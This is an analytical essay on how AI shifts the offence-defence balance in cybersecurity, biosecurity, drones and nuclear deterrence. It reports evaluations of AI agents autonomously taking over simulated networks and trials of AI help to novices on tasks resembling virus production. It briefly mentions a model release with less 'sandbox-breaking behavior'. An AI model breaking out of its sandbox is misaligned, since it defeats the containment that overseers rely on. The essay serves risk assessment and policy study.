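Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the offence-defence balance can change when both sides spend more. Scholars have often described the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if it takes $3 million to defeat an army that cost $1 million, $6 million should defeat an army that cost $2 million. But a wall along half of a country's border is almost useless, since attackers can walk round it, while doubling the spending would extend the wall along the whole border.

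They describe each kind of conflict with a contest success function, a formula that takes what the attacker and defender invest and gives the attacker's expected success. For zero-days, the attacker's success is the number of flaws he finds, multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

N is the number of flaws in the software. A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts, measured in units that each find one flaw on average. The formula uses minimums because nobody can find more flaws than there are. Better search tools have the same effect in this formula as more effort, so AI that improves equally for everyone raises A and D together.

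Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds each flaw with probability p. The attacker can use a flaw only if he finds it and the defender misses it, so he can expect 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws. That is 9 when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5, and 9 when p is 0.9. If both sides' tools improve equally, the attacker gains at first because the defender still misses most of the flaws he finds. Once p passes 0.5, the number of usable flaws falls because the defender finds most of the same flaws.

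The ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's follows the same curve. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the attacker wants to find, on average, one that the defender has missed. If the defender has found 50, the attacker needs to find only two, which takes a twenty-fifth of the defender's effort. If the defender has found 99, the attacker has to find all 100.

Even a low average number of usable flaws can be dangerous, because one may be enough to break in. When p is 0.99, the attacker has only about one usable flaw on average, but about a 63% chance of having at least one (1 − 0.9901¹⁰⁰). When p is 0.999, that chance is about 10%. A power station that must prevent every break-in would need to find practically every flaw, or have other ways of stopping an intruder.

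Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where large enough armies can fill the whole front and leave no weak spots. But some conflicts probably never come to favour the defender. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 90% hit, one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and ten get through in an attack of 100. Defence would eventually gain only if the ship could fill the air with interceptors, which they doubt is possible. In software, defenders can hope to catch up because a program has a limited number of flaws and each needs repairing only once.

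### Slow repairs and unequal budgets

The formula counts a flaw as fixed once a defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write the fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. The table extends the illustration to cases where defenders fix only some of the flaws they find before an attacker can use them.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | If they repair 80% | If they repair 50% |
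|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 | 50 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better tools help them once both sides find more than half of the flaws. If they repair 80%, that point comes later and attackers are left with far more flaws to exploit. If they repair half or less, that point never comes, and attackers gain whenever both sides get equally better at searching. Under these assumptions, whether defence gains in the long run depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws.

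Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. Real developers add some with almost every update, and a team that repairs 30 flaws a month but introduces 40 ends each month with 10 more than it started with. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

Another assumption is that what one side finds doesn't depend on what the other finds. Attackers and defenders with similar AI tools would probably find many of the same flaws, which favours defenders. If both sides found the same 50 flaws, a defender who repaired all of them would leave the attacker with none, instead of the 25 expected from independent searches. But a defender who repaired only half would still leave the attacker with 25.

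Defenders' budgets also differ. If a system has 100 flaws and an attacker finds 90, the attacker could expect 4.5 usable flaws against a bank that finds and repairs 95 of the 100, but 72 against a clinic that finds and repairs 20. The same AI could therefore make banks safer and clinics less safe, and an average across both would hide this difference.

### Arguments for each side

Computer security involves much more than finding flaws. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments from earlier research that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Some seem to contradict each other, such as the arguments that an attacker needs only one success and that he must get through every layer of defence. Both can be true, since he may need only one flaw in each layer but have to get through them all. If he has a 60% chance of getting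 through each of five layers, he has about an 8% chance of getting through all five. If AI raises his chance at each layer to 90%, his overall chance rises to 59%.

Attackers also choose their targets, timing and goals, while defenders have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems running. But defenders design their own networks, can watch what happens on them, and can recover from an attack. Lohn then asks how AI might change each argument. He finds the field too varied for a single answer and lists 44 effects he expects AI to have, though he calls his assessments preliminary.

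*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, argues that AI has on balance helped defenders so far, but that three developments could make it help attackers more.

The most powerful AI has become expensive to run. If a thorough AI search costs £10,000 per program, a company with 500 programs would need £5 million to check them all, while an attacker could pick five and spend £50,000. This advantage for the attacker is smaller for software that many organisations share, because one search can protect every user. It is greatest for programs and settings that only one organisation has, since nobody else will pay to check them.

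CNAS also worries that AI could carry out entire cyberattacks without people. Cyberattacks played a smaller part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine than many experts had predicted, and CNAS notes that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work. If AI could do this work in days, a government could coordinate cyberattacks with an invasion much more easily.

Finally, AI makes mistakes, and its mistakes usually hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker may not care if its AI crashes the target's computers, but a hospital whose AI repairs a flaw by shutting off the patient records has harmed itself about as badly as an attacker would have.

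### What direct tests have found

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested attack and defence against each other in 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking contests. In each match, two teams had to protect identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent to defend its computer and another to attack the opponent's. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025.

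Of the 46 attacking agents, 13 (28.3%) broke into the other team's computer, while 25 of the 46 defending agents (54.3%) repaired at least one flaw, a statistically significant difference. But defenders often broke their own services by changing settings that had nothing wrong with them. Only 11 defenders (23.9%) repaired a flaw and kept everything running, and only seven (15.2%) also kept the attacker out for the whole match. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

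The study's 23 matches are too few to establish near parity, though people sometimes describe the result that way. Attackers broke in 4.3 percentage points more often than defenders repaired a flaw without interrupting service. The 95% confidence interval ran from 13.6 points in the defenders' favour to 22.3 in the attackers', so the study could easily have missed a large advantage for either side.

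The rules also helped defenders, who started with full administrator access while attackers had only the target's address. The short matches left little time for a long attack, and people had to step in when agents got stuck. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and their paper urges defenders to adopt open-source tools of this kind. Still, the drop from 54% to 24% supports CNAS's point that having to keep services running makes defence much harder.

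Balassone and colleagues also cite the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency DARPA, as a demonstration that AI can repair software automatically. They note that there are still few tests of defence against live opponents in which services have to stay available.

Most other tests measure attack alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable Anthropic model, in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it try to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model,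 Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon did better, taking over the same network in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in three of ten attempts. CNAS's report, published in September 2025, found only early signs that AI could carry out complex operations by itself. Eight months later, two companies had models that could sometimes do so in a simulation.

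Like METR, AISI tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. It uses cybersecurity tasks and a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, which would make it nearly six times as long in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, but AISI couldn't tell whether they were the start of a faster one. Only six of its tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test was running out of hard tasks.

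These results don't measure how well the models would do against a defended network. In both simulations the model already had access to the network, nobody was trying to stop it, and it could set off alarms without any penalty. A long attack gives defenders many chances to catch it. If each step had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that stopped the attack, a model that would otherwise finish all 32 steps in 60% of attempts would finish in only about 12% (0.6 × 0.95³²). AISI is building new tests with active defences, which should be much more informative about the balance between attackers and defenders.

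In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and estimated that the AI model Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Only one of the benchmarks focuses explicitly on defence. They mostly measure exploitation, which means working out how to use a flaw to make a computer do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that.

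The distinction matters because defenders have less need to exploit flaws than attackers do. Defenders do benefit somewhat, because a model that can exploit a suspected flaw proves the flaw is real, which saves people from investigating false alarms. But better exploitation also makes known flaws more dangerous, because every published repair gives attackers a clue about what was wrong, and anyone who hasn't installed it is exposed. Epoch AI concludes that if models that are good at exploiting flaws became widely available, developers and users would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

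### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders rather than releasing it to everyone. The programme, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including companies that maintain software much of the internet depends on. The aim is for defenders to fix flaws in their software before attackers have AI that can find them.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws after a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and repaired 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

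Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Part of the increase may come from the money spent on searching, since Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table shows how many serious flaws had reached each stage by 22 May.

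| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many reports were only a few weeks old, and some repairs may have gone uncounted because maintainers didn't announce them. But Anthropic acknowledged that repairs were a bottleneck. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also reports a low repair rate across flaws of all severities, with 97 repaired of the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported to 281 projects.

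The security expert Bruce Schneier found the figures odd. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complains that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic withholds the details because publishing unrepaired flaws would put users at risk. This policy is sensible, but it makes the company's claims hard to check.

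Companies that own their code can repair it faster because they can assign paid staff to the work instead of persuading volunteers to do it. Such companies repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool Anthropic sells, which uses Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview.

The gap between findings and fixes in open-source software has since grown. According to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings on 2 November and marked 217 of them as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

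The ledger probably understates the repairs. In September, Anthropic claimed 421 fixes while its ledger showed 202, and VulnCheck criticised the mismatch. Many of the 37,966 findings are also minor or unchecked, so they don't all need urgent work. But only a very large undercount would change the conclusion that AI finds flaws in open-source software much faster than people repair them. In the illustration above, better searching by both sides could help defenders only if they repaired more than half of the flaws they found.

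Garrity thinks Anthropic exaggerated the danger. He tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that the company was credited with finding, and found evidence that attackers had used two of them. That is reassuring about the first seven months, but it isn't a good test of what would happen if attackers had a model like Mythos Preview. Some attacks also go unnoticed, and attackers may not have known about many of these flaws before a fix was available.

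Checking the findings is almost as slow as fixing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that people had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 suspected flaws when Anthropic launched a scanning service for open-source projects on 8 October. The new service leaves more of the checking to the projects' maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

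Curl is also the best evidence that defenders can eventually leave attackers with no flaws to exploit. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined it and found just one minor flaw. If repeated searches turn up almost nothing, attackers with similar tools may also find little. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world. Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, is much larger, and its core still seems to have plenty of flaws. In October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search it automatically. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the search cost more than a million dollars and found hundreds of serious flaws. Other contributors fixed more than 100 similar flaws during the ten days the search ran.

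A repair can also be slow to reach users after developers write it. Linux's developers released a repair for a particularly dangerous flaw in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for users, were still working on their own repairs on 31 October. By then, a researcher had seen strangers scanning the internet for computers that appeared to have the flaw.

Epoch AI counts OpenAI's Daybreak programme as a further investment in finding flaws. *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the launch announcement for OpenAI's flagship model, describes a plan to use Daybreak to expand access and loosen the model's restrictions on cybersecurity work. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Both companies thus give trusted defenders capabilities they withhold from everyone else.

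The value of such a head start depends on how much defenders repair before it ends. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and defenders have AI that finds 90% of them and repair half of what they find, while attackers with weaker tools find 30%. Attackers can then use about 17 flaws. Once they get equally good AI, they can use about 50, or only about 13 if defenders have repaired 95% of their findings by then. The head start may be short, since AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

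### Defenders with little money

Lohn points out that small organisations can't afford large security teams or the most talented defenders, although an attack on them can do serious harm. Most were not among Glasswing's first partners. Davison (2026) reported in June, in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, that Anthropic had since widened the programme. The Cloud Security Alliance counts about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, which still leaves out nearly every school, clinic and town council in the world.

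Defenders don't all need Mythos Preview to benefit from it. A clinic that uses Firefox is safer once it installs the update in which Mozilla repaired 271 flaws. But if the clinic also has a scanner whose manufacturer went out of business ten years ago, nobody will fix the scanner's flaws, and the clinic would have to replace it or disconnect it from the internet.

A software company also can't fix mistakes in an organisation's own settings. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its engineers used frontier models to look for such mistakes in AISI's own computer systems. A clinic could in principle do the same, but it would need to pay for the AI and have someone who understood the results. Anthropic recommends simpler precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs, because these work even when a repair arrives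 late.

Unlike clinics, volunteer maintainers get plenty of reports about flaws but too little help repairing them. Anthropic has partnered with an open-source foundation to help them sort through the reports. Paying people to write and test repairs would probably do more for security than finding another 10,000 flaws, and it would protect everyone who uses the software, including those no AI company has chosen as a partner.

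Companies that choose the partners also gain a kind of power that governments usually hold. Anthropic planned to expand Glasswing together with the US and allied governments, so hospitals in countries on bad terms with Washington may have to wait. The company also knows about thousands of flaws that nobody has repaired. A government that obtained the list, by legal order or by theft, could use it to attack. Fast repairs would also reduce this danger.

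The same is true of a government that wants to spy on its own citizens. An activist can't search her phone for flaws, but she has the same model as millions of other people, and its manufacturer can afford the best AI. If the manufacturer finds and fixes nearly every flaw, the secret police will have much more trouble reading her messages without seizing the phone. If her phone is too old to get updates, better AI will mostly help the police.

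## Biological weapons, drones and combined defences

A phone maker can fix a security flaw on millions of phones overnight with one software update, but defending against a biological weapon requires people to give each vaccine dose and install each air filter. So even if AI eventually gives defenders the advantage in cybersecurity, it may not do so where the targets are people and places.

Some of the differences help defenders. Malicious software takes almost no effort to copy and can reach a connected computer in seconds, whereas a physical attacker needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work. Clean air also protects people from diseases nobody has identified yet, while a software patch fixes only a flaw somebody has found.

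### The time and cost of biological defence

Defenders have little time in an outbreak. If infections double every five days, detecting the disease 30 days sooner lets the response begin six doublings earlier, when there are 1/64 as many cases. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin suggests that analysing public information well, such as posts by people who feel ill, might have revealed Covid about a month earlier.

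Protective equipment works from the first day, but only if people stored it beforehand. Vaccines take longest because, although AI might design one in days, researchers still have to test it on people and wait for the results. Regulators add further delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its final trial results.

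Defence will probably also cost far more than attack. Even if an attack costs £1 million and protecting a country from it costs £1 billion, a rich government can afford the defence, and a terrorist group may struggle to raise the million. The imbalance is more worrying when the attacker is another government, or when the country under attack is poor.

The main protection against biological attacks so far has been a shortage of capable attackers. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that people who want to commit a biological attack rarely have the expertise. Amodei fears that AI will supply it. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), he considers biological weapons the greatest concern because they are destructive and hard to defend against.

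Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, replies that an attacker has to complete many difficult steps. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is less than 1%. If AI raised the chance of success to 90% for three of the steps, the overall chance would be only about 5%, but if it did so for all seven, the overall chance would be 48%. The calculation assumes only one attempt at each step. With three independent attempts at each, the overall chance would be about 39% even without AI, although every failure costs money and gives the police another opportunity to notice.

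### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on whether AI supplies the missing skill comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading AI models without their usual safety filters, and the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus.

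Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial could also have missed a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

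Other results slightly favour AI. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models probably didn't triple novices' chances, but they may have improved them by half or not at all.

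If AI didn't help more because the novices lacked manual skill, a better chatbot might not help much. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An analysis by the non-profit SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, also found that bad advice was common. Newer models could correct that problem even if novices' manual skills didn't improve.

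AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that it raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as high. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds. Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28% on a test of virology troubleshooting, while the latest models scored up to 61% on their own. The novices evidently left much of the models' ability unused.

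*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The trial therefore provides little evidence about these users. It also provided a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

### What developers have reported since

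Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, so the newer evidence comes mostly from developers' system cards, which describe a model's abilities and how they were tested. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

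In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

The November card for Mythos 5.2 again puts the model below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's results from exercises in which teams of experts used the model. No team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. The model apparently saved experts a lot of time but was still poor at identifying which ideas were new or important.

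Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have changed it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that most of Anthropic's case rests on the model's failure to provide good strategic judgement and expert-level ideas in such exercises. The verdict therefore depends heavily on who takes part and how well they use the model.

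OpenAI rates a model's capability as "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to the 2025 system card *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI applied the High safeguards to that model as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold. Notebookcheck reports that GPT-6 Astra also remains at High, below the Critical level.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model. Those using Beam scored lower. This is some evidence that releasing Beam would give attackers little help they couldn't already get, but it doesn't show how much either model helps beyond an internet search. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, though Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

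Trained scientists may be a greater concern than novices. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Such use doesn't prove that they wanted a weapon, but trained scientists are closer to being able to make one than anyone in the 2025 trial.

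### Who gains from drones

A weapon that is hard to stop can still help a country defend itself, as cheap drones have helped Ukraine against a much larger country. Buterin pointed out in 2024 that Ukraine had destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet at little cost and without a navy of its own. These attacks helped protect the Ukrainian coast. On land, drones make it dangerous for either army to move in the open, which usually hurts the advancing army more.

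*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the spread of drones may favour attack, because a swarm is currently much cheaper to build and operate than to protect against. It bases this on Garfinkel and Dafoe's mainly theoretical work, not on battlefield costs. The cost of interception could change. If a thousand drones cost £1,000 each, the swarm costs £1 million. Shooting them all down would cost £20 million with interceptors at £20,000 each, but only £500,000 with a laser at £500 per drone. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) include lasers among the defences that AI could improve, and say the balance in physical defence depends on the context. They call their ratings speculative, and they wrote part of the post with AI.

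In a long war between countries, the side that can replace its losses has an advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a hypothetical example of automated factories that could double in number every two years if they made only more factories. A country that used 75% of them this way would have about 16 times as many after ten years, while one that used 50% would have about eight times as many. An authoritarian government might find it easier to reinvest so much or ignore environmental rules, which could shift power away from democracies. But democracies have shifted their economies to weapons production in wartime, and might do so again if they recognised the danger early enough.

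Rulers facing their own citizens have a much clearer advantage. The citizens have no air defences or weapons factories, and the government can block drone imports and jam the drones people already own. A swarm too weak to beat a foreign army could still break up a crowd, without relying on soldiers who might refuse the order. The Ukrainian example gives little reason to think citizens could resist, because Ukraine has a state, an army and foreign suppliers.

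*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that ten billion lethal drones the size of large beetles, enough for every person on Earth, would fit into one aircraft hangar, so someone might build them quickly and secretly. Making that many in a year would require producing about 27 million a day, which would be much harder to hide than a hangar. The drones would also have to reach their targets.

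### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A lead in AI would be less decisive if nuclear deterrence survived. AI could threaten deterrence by finding submarines, as Amodei fears, or by improving missile defence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a country with truly effective missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation, even if its strike missed some of the enemy's weapons.

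An attacker would need to be extraordinarily good at both destroying warheads in a first strike and intercepting the rest. If its enemy has 400 warheads, a first strike that destroys 90% and missile defence that stops 90% of the remainder would still let four through, and the prospect of losing four cities would probably deter most leaders. If both figures rise to 99%, the chance that any get through falls to about 4%. But the attacker could not rehearse such a war under realistic conditions, and its leaders would be risking their own cities on an AI system's estimate.

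The enemy could also build more warheads. With 4,000 instead of 400, the chance that at least one gets through rises to about a third. That might restore deterrence, but it would make a war far more destructive if deterrence failed. Building a missile defence could also provoke a war, because a rival might attack before the defence was ready.

AI could strengthen deterrence by making threats more credible. A country might program its weapons to retaliate automatically, so that an attacker couldn't hope to frighten its leaders into giving up. But this would also remove the chance for a person to stop an attack launched by mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov argued against launching a nuclear torpedo when his submarine's captain wrongly believed that war had begun.

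Deterrence also requires knowing whom to punish. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which Homeland Security News Wire cites, warns that AI could design biological agents that escape current methods of tracing an attack to its source. A government might then release a disease and deny responsibility, even if its rivals still had working nuclear weapons.

If deterrence survived, it would also protect nuclear-armed dictators. Foreign governments could not safely use a lead in AI to stop them from repressing their own people.

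### How the fields combine

A society could have excellent cyberdefence and still have no defence against an engineered disease. otto.barten and Martin express this worry as a "single domain theorem", which holds that defence fails completely if attackers can win in even one field where winning is enough for a takeover. This is true almost by definition, but it is hard to show that winning in one field would be enough. A plague could kill millions without putting anybody in power, and an attacker who wanted to govern afterwards would need other means.

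Buterin's proposals suggest how strong defences in one field could offset weak ones in another. The self-sufficient villages he wants for surviving a nuclear war would also cope better with a cyberattack on the electricity grid or a plague that kept lorry drivers at home. These defences limit the damage without stopping the attack, so they help most when the damage depends on other systems failing. They would help much less against a disease that kills nearly everyone it infects.

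Whether strong defences in one field can make up for weak ones in another also depends on the attacker's route. The table shows an attacker's chance of success when defences in one field let 50% of attacks through and those in two others let 10% through each. In the middle column, the attacker needs to win in only one field and picks the easiest, while in the right column, the attacker has to get past all three defences.

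| | One field is enough | All three are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Original defences | 50% | 0.5% |
| Halve the 50% chance | 25% | 0.25% |
| Halve one of the 10% chances | 50% | 0.25% |

If attackers need to succeed in only one field, only strengthening the weakest one helps, but if they need all three, halving their chance of success in any field is equally useful. RAND recommends making attackers face several barriers, since no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND suggests restricting access to AI, screening orders for materials, detecting misuse, and preparing to deter and respond to attacks.

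The right column assumes that the defences fail independently, which they might not. An intruder who hacked both the company that screens orders and the agency that watches for outbreaks would remove two defences at once. Hacking an automated army could also give the intruder control of its weapons. Cyberdefence therefore deserves special attention, even from people who worry more about plagues and drones.

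Barriers may also give only temporary protection. Seth Herd, commenting on otto.barten and Martin's post, expects them to work against AGI but not against AI that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He thinks they could provide months or years of greater safety.

### Defenders who obey the law

Attackers can also ignore rules that defenders accept. otto.barten and Martin, writing mainly about hostile AI systems, point out that a defensive AI has owners who must answer for what it does. A security company can protect its clients' computers but can legally do little outside them. Police can usually act only in their own territory and only after someone has broken the law. An attacker can take over other people's servers and pay for help with stolen money.

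In biology, too, vaccine researchers need volunteers' consent and a regulator's approval, while an attacker needs neither. Fable, the widely available version of Anthropic's latest model, blocks most biology research tasks unless an organisation obtains access to the less restricted Mythos (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). An honest researcher at a small university has to apply for access or do without, while an attacker may look for a way round the filters or use an open-weight model. Better filters reduce the burden on honest researchers. In early testing, the newest version of Fable blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says that its safeguards are equally robust.

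Obeying the law has advantages too. A lawful defender can buy compute openly, hire thousands of people and ask other governments for help, while an attacker has to hide. These advantages matter most when defenders have months to prepare, whereas an attacker benefits most from ignoring the law when the attack is over before a court or regulator can meet. Governments can reduce the attacker's advantage by agreeing on emergency powers in advance, with time limits and court review, but looser rules for defensive AI could threaten the people it is meant to protect.

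Authoritarian governments can avoid many of these limits when they defend themselves. They can make vaccination compulsory or seize a factory to make masks without waiting for a court. But they tend to punish the officials and doctors who report bad news. In an outbreak that doubles every five days, a month's delay in reporting could do more harm than their emergency powers prevent.

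## Who controls computing power, and how long a lead lasts

AI needs chips to run, whether it is looking for flaws in software, helping design a vaccine or picking out dissidents. Governments can count and withhold chips far more easily than ideas. Amodei's coalition strategy relies on this, since it would keep advanced chips away from autocracies.

### Training a model and running copies of it

A developer needs an enormous amount of computing power to train a frontier model, and then more for every copy it runs. Suppose two rival countries have the same model and each copy takes ten chips. A country with ten million chips can run a million copies, while a country with one million chips can run 100,000. If the second country had stolen the model, it would have avoided having to train it, but it would still have only a tenth as many copies working as engineers and hackers.

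Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also accounts for chips' memory and how fast they communicate with each other.

### Who has the chips

Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they tracked, and China about 15%. China's share had apparently reached 40% in early 2022, though they suspect gaps in their data inflated that figure. More recent estimates use customs records and count where new chips have gone. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

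The American share of new compute is rising. It was 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures relayed by Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China will own around 15% of the world's compute by 2031 and Europe around 5%.

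Most of the American compute belongs to a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent some of it to other organisations over the internet. As Pilz and colleagues point out, a supercomputer's location doesn't determine who owns it or who can use it.

A 10% share is a serious handicap in a race to train the best model, but it is enough for some kinds of repression. Suppose that 1.4 billion people each write 1,000 words a day, and that one chip running a small model can read 5,000 words a second. Reading everything would take about 3,200 chips. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute at Stanford University, puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, the H100 being a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute. A country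 with a tenth of that could read every message with less than 0.2% of its chips. More demanding uses, such as an AI agent that questions every citizen, would take far more. Still, denying chips to an autocrat will probably limit his ability to match foreign powers more than his ability to watch his own people.

### How a chip gets made

Democracies can withhold chips because a handful of companies make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's. It prints the circuits using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, then joins the finished silicon to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed data to the chip quickly. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix are major suppliers of this memory.

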